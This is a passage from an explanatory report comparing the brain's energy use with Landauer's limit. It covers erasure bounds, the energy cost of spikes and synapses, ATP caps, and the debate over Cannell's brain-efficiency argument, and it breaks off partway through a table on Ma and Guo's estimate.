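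A bound meant to hold for any mechanism has to include the heat given off by the chemistry that makes ATP. Dividing only 9.6 watts gives 3.2 × 10^21 erasures per second, but this assumes that the brain erases bits only with machinery that runs on ATP.

A stricter count would include only the energy that goes to signalling. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40% of the brain's energy, and 25% of the energy used in the grey matter of the cortex, goes to other tasks. Taking 40% off 20 watts leaves 12. Some of the remainder probably moves information without computing anything with it. For example, spikes travelling along axons account for an estimated 17% of the energy used in grey matter. Carlsmith thought none of these adjustments was likely to change the answer by an order of magnitude, and he kept 20 watts as a high-end figure.

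The table shows how the result changes with the power and the temperature.

| What the figure covers | Power | Temperature | Maximum erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the brain's heat, usual figure | 20 W | 310 K | 6.7 × 10^21 |
| All the brain's heat, from glucose use | 21.8 W | 310 K | 7.4 × 10^21 |
| Signalling only | 12 W | 310 K | 4.0 × 10^21 |
| Low estimate of brain power | 10 W | 310 K | 3.4 × 10^21 |
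| Spiking in the cortex | 3.66 W | 310 K | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Computation in the cortex, by Levy and Calvert's estimate | 0.1 W | 310 K | 3.4 × 10^19 |
| All the brain's heat, two degrees warmer | 20 W | 312 K | 6.7 × 10^21 |
| All the brain's heat, released at room temperature | 20 W | 293 K | 7.1 × 10^21 |

Most of these choices change the answer by less than a factor of six. The exception is Levy and Calvert's figure of 0.1 watts, which lowers it by a factor of 200. That figure is for the cortex alone, and to get it they had to decide which processes in a neuron count as computation.

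The smaller results are more realistic if those decisions are right, but they can't serve as upper bounds for someone who doubts them. If Thagard is right that proteins inside neurons process information, some of the energy that neuroscientists attribute to maintenance would actually power computation, and a bound based on 12 watts or 0.1 watts might be too low. Using all 20 watts gives a looser bound but avoids this problem, because the total includes the heat from any hidden process.

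Twenty watts is a round number, not a strict maximum, and the calculation from glucose gives 21.8 watts. A brain that used 25 watts could erase up to 8.4 × 10^21 bits per second. The difference hardly matters to an argument about orders of magnitude, but it is a reason not to rely on the second digit of 6.7 × 10^21.

### Which temperature to use

Temperature affects the bound much less than power does. One degree is 0.3% of 310 kelvin, so a fever of 39 °C would lower it by less than 1%.

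Riedel told Open Philanthropy that the relevant temperature for Landauer's limit is essentially that of the skull and blood, because the brain has to push its entropy out through them. Putting entropy into colder surroundings takes less heat, but the brain contains no colder reservoir, and any such reservoir would soon be used up. To erase more bits with the same energy in a cold room, the brain would need a very exotic mechanism, such as a link to the cold surroundings through electromagnetic waves.

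Even if the brain could release all its heat at a room temperature of 20 °C, the bound would rise by only 6%.

### Whether the principle applies to a working brain

Wolpert told Open Philanthropy about several complications. One is that Landauer's principle concerns decreases in entropy during each step of a calculation, while the brain's entropy changes little over time. Energy and information keep flowing through the brain, but its overall condition stays roughly the same, which physicists call a non-equilibrium steady state.

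The difficulty shows up in the general formula, which *Is Stochastic Thermodynamics the Key to Understanding the Energy Costs of Computation?* gives in a form that allows for surroundings at several temperatures:

ΔS + Σ Qᵢ/kTᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ΔS is the change in the system's Shannon entropy, measured with natural logarithms, and Qᵢ is the heat it releases into surroundings at temperature Tᵢ. For a brain over a whole day, ΔS is close to zero. If the surroundings are all at one temperature, the formula then requires only that the brain doesn't absorb heat overall, so it doesn't limit how many bits the brain erased during the day.

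The limit applies again when the steps are considered separately. Wolpert suggested a toy model in which the brain performs one computation at a time. New input raises its entropy, and the computation lowers it again before the next input arrives. Suppose each input has 1,000 evenly random bits and the brain clears them all before taking in more. Its entropy doesn't change over a full cycle, but each clearing still releases at least 1,000 kT ln 2 of heat. At 20 watts, the brain could repeat this cycle at most 6.7 × 10^18 times per second, which is again 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Wolpert agreed that the bound applies in this model. The bound assumes that the brain recovers no energy while its entropy is rising.

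Real brains do many computations at once, and the bits involved are not independent. Wolpert mentioned correlations between bits that are far apart. Two memory cells that always match hold only one bit of entropy between them. A mechanism that used the match could clear both using as little as kT ln 2 of energy, so 20 watts could reset 1.3 × 10^22 such cells per second. The information lost would still be at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. The erasure bound therefore limits how much information the brain loses, and the number of cells it resets could be higher. The number cannot be higher if, as with Alice and Bob, no mechanism can use the correlation.

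Wolpert's other complication was that the brain has several heat baths, meaning its parts release heat into different surroundings. If the baths differ only in temperature, this has little effect on the bound. Sandberg puts the flow of blood through the brain at 750 to 1,000 millilitres per minute. If blood holds about as much heat as water, carrying off 20 watts would warm it by 0.3 to 0.4 °C, and a temperature difference of that size changes the bound by about 0.1%.

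Riedel and Wolpert both accepted the calculation, but Wolpert only as a first pass. Riedel was very convinced that Landauer's principle limits the brain to about 10^22 erasures per second. Wolpert thought a popular science journal might publish the calculation but a physics journal would not, and he said a rigorous version would take a large research project.

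## How much energy neurons and synapses use compared with the limit

The more energy the brain's neurons use to erase each bit, the further the brain falls short of 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Published estimates of this energy range from about 10^5 to about 10^11 times the Landauer limit, largely because researchers have compared three different quantities with the limit.

Some researchers take a single physical event, such as a spike, and divide its energy by the limit. They don't need a theory of what the event computes, but without one they can't tell how many bits it erases. A spike that uses 10^10 times the limit might erase one bit very inefficiently, or 10^10 bits with perfect efficiency. Other researchers measure how much information a cell transmits and calculate the energy per bit, but the cell may also erase bits that never appear in its output. To compare the whole brain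 with the limit, researchers estimate how many bits it erases per second and divide its 20 watts by the minimum power needed to erase them.

The table gives each result as a multiple of Landauer's limit, kT ln 2. Where researchers counted ATP molecules, the conversion uses 20 to 25 kT per molecule, which is 29 to 36 times the limit.

| Type of comparison | What it covers | Multiple of kT ln 2 | Measured or modelled |
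|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per event | One ion crossing a neuron's membrane | 6 | Calculated from the membrane voltage |
| Energy per event | A nerve signal jumping between two gaps in an axon's insulation | 1.7 × 10^6 | Calculated from capacitance and voltage |
| Energy per event | One release of neurotransmitter and the response to it | 3 × 10^6 to 6 × 10^6 | Modelled from counts of ions and ATP |
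| Energy per event | One spike | 8 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^10 | Modelled; the lower figure uses measured cell shapes |
| Energy per bit | Sending a bit across a synapse in a fly's eye | 3 × 10^5 to 4 × 10^6 | Information measured, energy modelled from recordings |
| Energy per bit | Sending a bit within a fly's photoreceptor or interneuron | 3 × 10^7 to 4 × 10^8 | Information measured, energy modelled from recordings |
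| Energy per bit | Learning a bit at a synapse | 7 × 10^6 | Estimate from earlier research |
| Energy per bit | Computing a bit in a cortical neuron | About 10^8 | Energy audit combined with a theory of neural computation |
| Power over minimum power | The whole brain | 7 × 10^10 | Power measured, lost bits simulated |
| Energy per bit | Building a protein | 26 (at 300 K) | Energy measured, minimum calculated |
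| Energy per bit | Copying DNA | 165 (at 300 K) | Energy measured, minimum calculated |

### Spikes and synaptic events

Moving one singly charged ion across a neuron's membrane through 110 millivolts, the full swing of a spike, takes 1.8 × 10^-20 joules. That is about 4 kT, or six times the Landauer limit. A spike takes far more energy because it moves hundreds of millions of ions.

The membrane works like a capacitor, so the number of ions needed to change its voltage depends on its area. Georgiev and colleagues used the formula

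N = A f ΔV C / q,

where A is the membrane's area, f is the fraction of it that has no insulation, ΔV is the change in voltage, C is the capacitance per unit area and q is the charge on one ion. They took the average lengths and widths of neurons' branches from 749 digital reconstructions. With these, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10^8 sodium ions for a whole neuron. The actual number is about four times higher, because potassium starts flowing out while sodium is still flowing in and cancels part of its effect. That makes 6 × 10^8 sodium ions per spike. The neuron's pumps remove three for each ATP molecule they split, so clearing them takes 2 × 10^8 ATP.

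Georgiev and colleagues then added the energy for the incoming signals that make the neuron fire and for the neurotransmitter it then releases. The total was 3.6 × 10^8 ATP per spike, or 23.3 picojoules, which is 7.8 × 10^9 times the limit. The same energy could push 1.3 billion charges across the membrane.

This is probably an underestimate for people. All but six of the 749 neurons came from mice and rats, and human neurons tend to have longer branches. The calculation also assumes that each ATP molecule provides about 15 kT of energy. At 20 to 25 kT per molecule, the energy used would be between 1.0 × 10^10 and 1.3 × 10^10 times the limit.

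Sandberg reports a rougher estimate by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that a spike uses 10^-10 joules (about 10^9 ATP), which is 3.4 × 10^10 times the limit, and that a synaptic transmission uses 10^-14 joules. If the brain produces 10^11 spikes and 10^15 synaptic transmissions per second, the spikes use 10 watts and the transmissions use another 10, which adds up to the brain's entire 20 watts. This leaves nothing for cell maintenance, so either his energies or his rates must be somewhat too high.

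At a synapse, the axon releases neurotransmitter from small sacs called vesicles. By the figures Georgiev and colleagues use, releasing one vesicle and recycling its contents takes 23,400 ATP. The receiving neuron then lets in about 380,000 sodium ions and 10,000 calcium ions, and pumping them out takes another 137,000 ATP. The total of about 160,000 ATP is between 4.6 million and 5.8 million times the Landauer limit, above the 3.4 million that Meier's figure implies. Many spikes that reach a synapse release no vesicle. If one in four releases one, as Georgiev and colleagues assume, the average is about 40,000 ATP per arriving spike.

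*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the cortex's energy use, based on measurements of glucose use, by its density of synapses. In primates, the result is between 160,000 and 280,000 ATP per synapse per second, enough for only one or two vesicles. The study found that this figure hardly changes as a brain develops, even though the number of synapses and the energy use both change greatly.

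Sending a signal along an axon also takes far more energy than the limit. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) used the axon's capacitance to calculate that a signal takes 5 × 10^-15 joules to jump from one gap in the insulation to the next. One gap and the insulated stretch next to it have a capacitance of about 9 × 10^-13 farads. Charging them to 0.11 volts stores ½CV² of energy, which the axon loses every time a signal passes. That is 1.7 million times the limit to move a signal about one millimetre. Each jump involves only about 600,000 charges, so the energy per charge is again a few kT.

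At these energies, a vesicle release can erase at most about six million bits, and a spike at most about 3 × 10^10, even on Meier's higher figure. Dividing an energy by the limit gives only the maximum number of operations it could power, and the neuron may carry out far fewer. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the cortex works at the limit, but they do so by treating every 2.97 × 10^-21 joules as one logical operation.

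### The energy needed to send a bit

Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson published the first estimates of the energy neurons use per bit in 1998. They studied the blowfly retina, where an experimenter can control the input. The team presented known amounts of information to the photoreceptors by varying the brightness of a light (Collell and Fauquet, 2015, *Brain activity and cognition*). These cells respond with graded signals, which are voltages that vary smoothly, unlike spikes.

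Researchers who use this method record a cell's voltage and how easily current passes through its membrane. They then use a model of the membrane to calculate the flows of ions, which determine how much ATP the cell's ion pumps must use. The energy estimate therefore depends on the model, whereas the information rate comes fairly directly from the recordings.

Laughlin's team found that sending one bit across a chemical synapse took about 10^4 ATP molecules. Spikes and graded signals, whether in a photoreceptor or in an interneuron that relays its output, took 10^6 to 10^7 ATP molecules per bit. The synapse therefore used about 3 × 10^5 times Landauer's limit per bit, and the other signals used between 3 × 10^7 and 4 × 10^8 times the limit.

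Later papers disagree about the figure for the synapse. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002), including Laughlin, cite the same 1998 experiments for more than 100,000 ATP per bit, ten times the earlier figure. Collell and Fauquet keep the figure of 10^4 ATP but equate it with 5 × 10^-14 joules. That would require each ATP molecule to release more than 1,000 kT. A molecule actually releases 20 to 25 kT, so 10^4 ATP is about 10^-15 joules. Jan Karbowski's review *Information Thermodynamics* gives about 10^5 kT per bit for a chemical synapse, which fits 10^4 ATP much better than 10^5.

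The energy per bit also depends on how active the cell is. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* compares four kinds of photoreceptor at different light levels. In all four, brighter light raised the information rate and lowered the energy per bit, by about threefold in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and about tenfold in two larger flies, *Sarcophaga* and *Calliphora*. Much of this reduction occurs because a photoreceptor uses a fixed amount of energy even in darkness, and in dim light that energy is spread over fewer bits. In daylight the energy per bit levels off. A single ratio to Landauer's limit for each type of cell therefore leaves out some variation, although a factor of ten is small compared with a gap of 10^7.

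Storing information also takes far more energy per bit than the limit. Karbowski gives about 5 × 10^6 kT for each bit that a synapse acquires during learning, or 7 million times the limit. He describes this as similar to the energy for sending a bit, but it is about fifty times more. Learning still uses only a small part of the brain's energy, because synapses learn slowly. At low firing rates, the chemical processes that change a synapse's strength use only 4 to 11% as much energy as synaptic transmission.

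### Separating computation from communication

A neuron both computes bits and sends them to other neurons. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) tried to separate the energy used for each task with a budget that assigns the cortex's ATP use to different jobs. They counted what a neuron does with its inputs before it fires as computation, and spikes as communication, since a spike carries the result to other neurons.

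*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that computation uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. An earlier version of its energy audit estimated 0.2 watts for computation and more than 20 times as much for communication. In both versions, a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the least energy that physics allows per bit.

Their figures, combined with a count of neurons, give roughly the same answer. In the first version, each neuron computes at least 7 bits per second. Dividing 0.2 watts among the 1.6 × 10^10 neurons of the human cortex gives 1.2 × 10^-11 watts per neuron. At 7 bits per second, that is 1.7 × 10^-12 joules per bit, or 6 × 10^8 times the limit. With the revised 0.1 watts, the factor is 3 × 10^8.

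The factor depends heavily on leaving out communication. If the 3.5 watts used for communication are counted as part of the energy for each computed bit, the factor grows to about 10^10. The smaller figure is better for measuring how efficiently neurons combine their inputs, but the larger one is more relevant to the erasure bound, because that bound starts from all the energy the brain uses.

The audit's biological details are less certain than its total, but they matter less. For example, Levy and Calvert give two predictions, 2,500 and 2,000, for the number of synaptic transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire, while Georgiev and colleagues assume an average of 578. A fourfold disagreement would change the gap by less than one order of magnitude.

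### Bits lost by the whole brain

The number of bits transmitted is only a proxy for the number erased. In *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, Monteforte and Wolf (2010) estimated how much information a network of neurons loses. They simulated sparse, randomly connected networks of up to 10,000 neurons in which the signals that encourage firing and those that suppress it roughly cancel. Many neuroscientists think the cortex works this way, because it would explain why cortical neurons fire so irregularly.

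Monteforte and Wolf calculated how the difference between two nearly identical states of a simulated network of neurons changes over time. The difference shrinks in some directions and grows exponentially in others. Each direction has a growth rate, called a Lyapunov exponent, and the sum of the positive exponents is the rate at which an observer loses information about the network's state. If an uncertainty doubles every tenth of a second, the observer loses ten bits per second. In the simulations, the loss was about one bit per spike per neuron, roughly as much information as experiments suggest a spike in the sensory cortex carries.

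Sandberg applied this result to the brain. Uncertainty can't keep growing without end in a network with a limited range of states, so the network must also merge states that were once different, which throws information away. He assumed 10^11 neurons that each fire about once per second, which gives a loss of 10^11 bits per second. With the correct value for the Landauer limit, losing that many bits requires at least

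10^11 × 2.97 × 10^-21 = 3 × 10^-10 watts.

The brain's 20 watts is 7 × 10^10 times the Landauer minimum. If neurons fire only once every ten seconds, the low end of Carlsmith's range, the ratio is ten times larger. Sandberg's figure for the minimum was 1.3 × 10^-10 watts because of his mistake with the logarithm.

The count of lost bits is the weak point, because it comes entirely from a simulation. Monteforte and Wolf used theta neurons, a simplified model that describes each cell with a single number and includes the instability that starts a spike. Earlier studies used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a common model without that instability, and found no positive exponents, so by the same method those networks would lose no information. Real neurons have the instability, so the theta model is probably the better guide, but the result depends on how the model treats a single cell.

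A bigger problem is that one number per neuron leaves out everything happening inside the cell. A neuron has many thousands of ion channels and other proteins that constantly change state, and the simulation counts none of the information they lose. This is reasonable if the brain computes with spikes. Someone who agrees with Paul Thagard that proteins process information would say the simulation left out most of the computing. The gap of eleven orders of magnitude therefore can't be used against his view, because the calculation is based on the assumption that the brain computes with spikes.

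### Molecular machines close to the limit

Some machinery inside cells runs much closer to the limit than spikes do. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, studied ribosomes, which build proteins by joining amino acids in the order given by a strand of genetic material. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so if they are equally common, choosing the right one requires log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. The minimum energy for each choice is kT ln 20, about 1.24 × 10^-20 joules at 300 kelvin.

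A cell uses four ATP molecules for each amino acid it adds to a protein, two to prepare the amino acid and two to attach it. Kempes and colleagues put the energy from these four molecules at 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, which is 26 times Landauer's minimum. They found that copying DNA, which has four letters and so carries two bits per letter, uses 165 times the minimum.

Kempes and colleagues' minimum leaves out most of the entropy that amino acids lose when they go from drifting through the cell to a fixed place in a chain. Treating every amino acid in the pool as distinguishable includes some of that entropy, which raises the minimum by a factor of 1.6 and lowers the gap to a factor of about 16. Running a whole cell usually adds little to the energy used per amino acid, and a mammalian cell is about as efficient as a single ribosome. Only the smallest bacteria use much more energy per useful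 amino acid, because most of their ribosomes' work goes into replacing damaged proteins.

Energy use varies more among other molecular machinery. *Impedance Matching and the Choice Between Alternative Pathways* gives a range of 20 to 10^4 times the minimum for molecular systems in biology. For synapses, Kempes and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum.

David Wolpert, who co-wrote the ribosome paper, told Open Philanthropy that he expects neurons to be much less efficient than ribosomes, though he doesn't know. He pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to move a single bit along an axon. He therefore expects estimates of how much the brain computes to be far too high if they are based on Landauer's principle.

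The ribosome result makes it harder to rule out hidden computing in the brain by arguing that biology wastes too much energy. Neurons contain ribosomes and thousands of other kinds of molecular machine, and evolution has evidently produced some that handle information within a factor of 30 of the limit. If the brain used all 20 watts to run machinery as efficient as a ribosome, it could process about 2.6 × 10^20 bits per second, which is far below the erasure bound but more than a billion times the 10^11 bits in Sandberg's estimate. Nobody has shown that neurons use such machinery for thinking, and ribosomes make proteins, which take far longer to produce than a spike.

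### A cap based on ATP

The size of the energy packets that cells use sets a tighter limit on hidden computing. *Omnipresent Maxwell's demons orchestrate information management in living cells* estimates that erasing a bit at Landauer's limit would take only about 3% of the energy from one ATP molecule. If each useful operation in the brain requires at least one ATP, the brain can't perform more operations per second than the number of ATP molecules it splits per second.

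If each ATP molecule supplies 20 to 25 kT, the brain's 20 watts could produce about 2 × 10^20 ATP per second. The real number should be lower because not all of that energy reaches ATP. It can be calculated from glucose use without assuming an energy per ATP molecule. Georgiev and colleagues put the brain's glucose consumption at 0.31 micromoles per gram per minute and its mass at 1,509 grams. With 32 ATP from each glucose molecule, that makes 1.5 × 10^20 ATP per second.

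The ATP cap is therefore roughly 30 to 45 times lower than the erasure bound. Thagard's estimate of 10^21 calculations per second is within the erasure bound but exceeds the ATP cap, because the proteins in his estimate would have to perform about seven calculations for every ATP molecule the brain splits.

That isn't impossible, because the premise of one ATP per operation is a generalisation about cells, not a law of physics. A pump already moves three sodium ions out for each ATP, and those ions can later flow back in one at a time. If each ion's passage counted as a useful operation, at about 4 kT each, 20 watts could power 1.1 × 10^21 operations per second. Ribosomes partly support the premise, since they use four ATP to specify 4.3 bits, or about one ATP per bit.

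## What speed, reliability and distance add to the minimum cost

Ribosomes use 26 times the minimum energy per bit, kT ln 2, and no working computer or neuron reaches that minimum either. A device could reach it only by erasing bits infinitely slowly. In practice, erasing bits at a useful speed, protecting them from thermal noise and moving them around all take extra energy. This would lower the bound of 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second only if physics required the extra energy for every possible mechanism. If only familiar chips and cells need it, the bound stays the same and the brain works further below it.

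### Speed

Fast erasure takes more energy because of friction. When a particle moves through water, the drag on it grows in proportion to its speed. Pulling it a distance ℓ in a time τ takes a force of γℓ/τ, where γ is the drag coefficient, so the work done against friction is γℓ²/τ. Halving the time doubles this work. For slow erasures, the total is therefore

heat released ≈ kT ln 2 + B/τ,

where B is a constant that depends on the device.

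For the glass bead that Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto trapped with a laser, B was about 8 kT-seconds. A 40-second erasure released about 0.2 kT more heat than the limit. By the same formula, a 10-second erasure would release 0.8 kT more than the limit, bringing the total to more than twice the limit.

A bead two micrometres wide is much larger than the parts of a cell. The drag coefficient equals kT/D, where D measures how fast a particle diffuses, so B is roughly kTℓ²/D. A small ion in water has a D of about 10^-9 square metres per second. Moving it 5 nanometres, about the thickness of a neuron's membrane, gives a B of 2.5 × 10^-8 kT-seconds, about 300 million times smaller than the bead's.

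Friction on such an ion would double the energy per erasure only if each erasure took as little as 36 nanoseconds. At that speed, the brain's 20 watts could power half as many erasures per second as the bound allows, using about 1.2 × 10^14 ion-sized parts, or roughly one per synapse. A synapse contains thousands of molecules, so the same work could be spread over more parts, each running more slowly and losing less to friction. Speed alone therefore hardly lowers the bound.

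### Reliability

A memory cell needs an energy barrier between its two states, or thermal noise will flip the bit. The probability that noise carries the cell over a barrier of height E in one attempt is about e^(−E/kT). To get this down to 10^-15, the barrier must be

E = kT ln 10^15 = 34.5 kT,

which at body temperature is 1.48 × 10^-19 joules, or 0.92 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by moving through one volt.) If the brain lost this much energy at every operation, its 20 watts could power only 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second, about a fiftieth of the erasure bound.

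But a device can erase a bit while losing much less energy than the height of its barrier. Jun and colleagues, for example, needed only about 0.71 kT per erasure with a barrier of 13 kT.

A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose a device erases a random bit by slowly raising the energy of state 1 while the cell is free to hop between states. When state 1 is E above state 0, the cell is in state 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)), and only then does raising the energy further take any work. Adding up the work from zero to a final height E gives

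W = kT ln 2 − kT ln(1 + e^(−E/kT)).

At a height of 34.5 kT, the second term is about 10^-15 kT. The bit is wrong only once in 10^15 times, yet the device has done no more than kT ln 2 of work. The device can then block the hopping and lower state 1 again, which returns almost no energy because the cell is almost never in that state.

Raising state 1 suddenly wastes much more energy. Half the time the cell is in state 1, and the sudden change lifts it the full 34.5 kT, which it gives off as heat when it drops to state 0. The average loss is 17 kT, or 25 times the limit. Reliability therefore takes a lot of energy only when a device also has to be fast or simple.

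Cells lose energy on this scale. A reaction driven by one ATP molecule releases 20 to 25 kT, which makes a backward step 500 million to 70 billion times less likely than a forward one. This is one reason to take seriously the ATP cap of about 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second.

### Distance

Moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A train can carry a memory stick without losing any of its data, and the energy the train uses does not depend on how many bits are on the stick. Wires and axons use energy because they send a bit by changing a voltage.

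A wire works like a long, thin capacitor. Connecting it to a fixed voltage V stores ½CV² of energy, where C is its capacitance, and loses the same amount as heat in its resistance. The wire loses the stored half when it discharges, so each change of voltage releases ½CV². Capacitance grows with length, which is why distance matters. Wires in Intel's 14-nanometre chips have a capacitance as low as 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre. At half a volt, changing the voltage of one millimetre of such wire releases about 19 femtojoules, or six million times the Landauer limit. (A femtojoule is 10^-15 joules.)

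This loss also falls if the device slows down. If the voltage rises gradually over a time τ much longer than RC, where R is the wire's resistance, the heat is only about CV² × RC/τ.

Axons lose energy in a similar way when a spike changes their voltage. A bare axon has more capacitance than an insulated one, so it uses more energy. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gives an average radius of 0.2 micrometres for the axons of one type of neuron in monkey cortex. With the usual membrane capacitance of one microfarad per square centimetre, charging one millimetre of such an axon through 0.11 volts takes 76 femtojoules, compared with Merkle's figure of 5 femtojoules for about a millimetre of insulated axon.

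Sandberg quotes a far higher figure for bare axons, 5 nanojoules per centimetre (500,000 femtojoules per millimetre). An axon would have to be hundreds of micrometres wide to lose that much energy. Squid have giant axons of that size, but the human cortex doesn't.

### Cannell's argument that the brain is near a practical limit

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022), posted on the forum LessWrong, combines these three requirements into an argument about the brain. Cannell wanted to know how much computer hardware could still improve after it matched the brain. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two more decades, or reach the limit much sooner if AI sped up the work. If the brain is already near the limit, hardware could improve only a little after matching it.

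His limit applies to small, fast, irreversible computers that work at ordinary temperatures. He accepts that reversible computers are possible in theory, but thinks they would be too large or too slow. They have to keep intermediate results, and errors build up unless the computer spends energy to erase them.

Cannell argued that a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, and a less reliable one about 0.1. He treated a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each using this energy to pass a bit to the next. That gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre for reliable signals, and about 10 at lower voltage with complex error correction. Reliable signalling at 10 bits per second would take about 1 watt over all the brain's axons and dendrites, whose total length, inferred from his numbers, is about a million kilometres.

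For synapses, Cannell assumed that each arriving signal requires a multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. A synapse represents quantities by the number of ions that cross its membrane, and this number varies randomly. With N ions, the variation is about √N, so the synapse can distinguish roughly √N levels. Eight bits means 256 levels, which takes 256², or about 65,000 ions. Cannell rounded this to 100,000 and allowed 0.1 electronvolts for each, which comes to 1.6 × 10^-15 joules per operation. For the whole brain, he estimated a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for synapses.

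Adding the wiring brings the estimated minimum power to 1 to 2 watts. Assuming the brain uses 10 watts, this estimate puts it within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

Cannell's result is consistent with the much larger gaps that other researchers found, because he used a different limit. His minimum energy for one synaptic operation is 540,000 times kT ln 2, so 20 watts could power at most 1.2 × 10^16 operations per second. If he is right, the brain's real capacity is far below the erasure bound.

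### Replies about wires

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking these claims, and another reader promised to match it. Much of the debate that followed was about wires.

Critics with a background in physics objected to treating a metal wire as a row of tiles. When a transistor connects a short wire to a voltage source, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. Neighbouring stretches never hold different bits, so there is nothing to erase. The loss depends on the wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance, not on the electron wavelength that Cannell used to set the size of a tile. The tile model came from Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov's work on chips packed as densely as possible, where each switch has to send its output to several others nearby. For long wires, they used the ordinary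 capacitance formula.

Cannell's best evidence was that his figure of 100 femtojoules per millimetre matches real chips. But the capacitance formula also gives a figure in that range, because chips run their wires at about half a volt to operate the transistors at the ends. The wires could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts, which would make the energy loss roughly 500,000 times smaller, since it grows with the square of the voltage. To get that saving, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or invent a switch that works at much lower voltages. Prototypes of some of these devices exist, but the critic who made this argument didn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

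Real signals also use less energy than the proposed minimum. One commenter calculated that a data cable loses 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure of 10. In the brain itself, Merkle's insulated axon also falls below that figure, using about 5 femtojoules per millimetre for each spike.

Cannell conceded that he should not have called his wire limit "fundamental". He said he meant a trade-off between size, speed and energy, and agreed that larger signals, such as electromagnetic waves, can use much less energy per bit. He also accepted that his model would fail if electrons could travel much further than a nanometre before interacting, as they might in carbon nanotubes. He still thought it was significant that chips and axons had ended up with similar losses. The critic agreed that large savings on ordinary chips would be very hard to achieve.

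The wire argument therefore describes current engineering fairly well, but it does not lower the erasure bound.

### Replies about reliable switching and synapses

A device can erase a bit reliably while losing close to kT ln 2 if it works slowly enough, as the slow-erasure calculation and the experiment with a 13 kT barrier show. Cannell was therefore right about time but wrong about errors when he wrote that kT ln 2 applies only at "the useless limit of 50% success/error probability or infinite transition time". Michael Frank, whose work Cannell cited, distinguishes between the energy a device uses to represent a bit and the energy it loses when it changes the bit. The energy that represents the bit has to be large for the bit to be reliable, but the device can lose much less than that when it changes the bit.

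One commenter showed that a group of bits could share the energy needed for reliability. Suppose a device erases 100 bits together by giving every pattern except all zeros a higher energy. Because there are 2^100 patterns, the energy gap must be about 100 kT ln 2 to offset their number, plus perhaps 50 kT for reliability. The total is about 119 kT, or 1.2 kT per bit, whereas erasing each bit separately with a 50 kT gap would take 50 kT per bit.

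Cannell answered that a device that can only erase bits 100 at a time doesn't really have 100 bits, and that each bit needs its own barrier to be stable. He classed methods that recover the barrier's energy as partly reversible computing, which his limit excludes. This defends his claim about ordinary irreversible devices, but it also means his limit comes from an assumption about design.

Another commenter objected that a single spike involves thousands of neurotransmitter molecules and ions, and that pumping each one back is irreversible, and asked how such a system could be anywhere near the most efficient possible. Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than pass on one bit, and that it needs many ions to precisely store a weight, multiply the incoming signal by it, and change it during learning. The commenter answered that this didn't explain why so much redundancy was necessary.

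The commenter is right if the comparison is with Landauer's limit. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so the minimum energy needed to overwrite both is at most 16 kT ln 2. Cannell's minimum is over 30,000 times higher because he assumes that the synapse represents numbers as counts of ions. He argued that a digital multiplier would use a similar amount of energy at about 8-bit precision, because it needs many transistors and wires.

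His result also depends heavily on the 8 bits, because each bit of precision removed cuts the number of ions by a factor of four. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Five bits would take about 1,000 ions, which would lower the minimum for synapses 64-fold. He acknowledges that many synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the most precise ones dominate the average.

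Gietelink Oldenziel announced the winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* in July 2023, after more than 100 technical comments. He had said in advance that he would reward arguments that moved the debate forward and not judge who was right, so the award didn't settle whether the brain is near a practical limit.

### Ma and Guo's figure of 79%

Cannell compared the brain with a practical limit, but Ma and Guo claim that it is close to Landauer's limit itself. They get 79% by dividing a minimum of 2.37 watts by the 3 watts they assign to computing and communication. To calculate the minimum, they assume 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the highest rate their model allows, and 128 bits (two 64-bit numbers) erased per FLOP.

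The preprint derives the FLOP/s figure from an estimate of how much the brain could store. It divides a capacity of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes by the size of three 64-bit numbers (two inputs and one output), and assumes that the brain goes through its whole memory every 50 milliseconds. The capacity comes from counting the different moments at which neurons could fire, treating moments as different if they are a Planck time (5.4 × 10^-44 seconds) apart. A Planck time is far shorter than any process in a cell. The preprint suggests that neurons might actually distinguish moments that are between an attosecond (10^-18 seconds) and a picosecond (10^-12 seconds) apart.

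The preprint also gives a conservative storage estimate of 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, which assumes simpler connections between groups of neurons. Using it would lower the result about 900-fold. A separate method counts one operation for nearly every synapse on a neuron each time the neuron fires. The method's maximum requires every neuron to fire 2,000 times per second, while Carlsmith's most plausible range for the average is 0.1 to 1 times per second. The table applies Ma and Guo's 128 bits and 3 watts to each case.

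| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | Minimum power | Share of 3 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum storage | 6.24 × 10^18 | 2.37 W | 79% |
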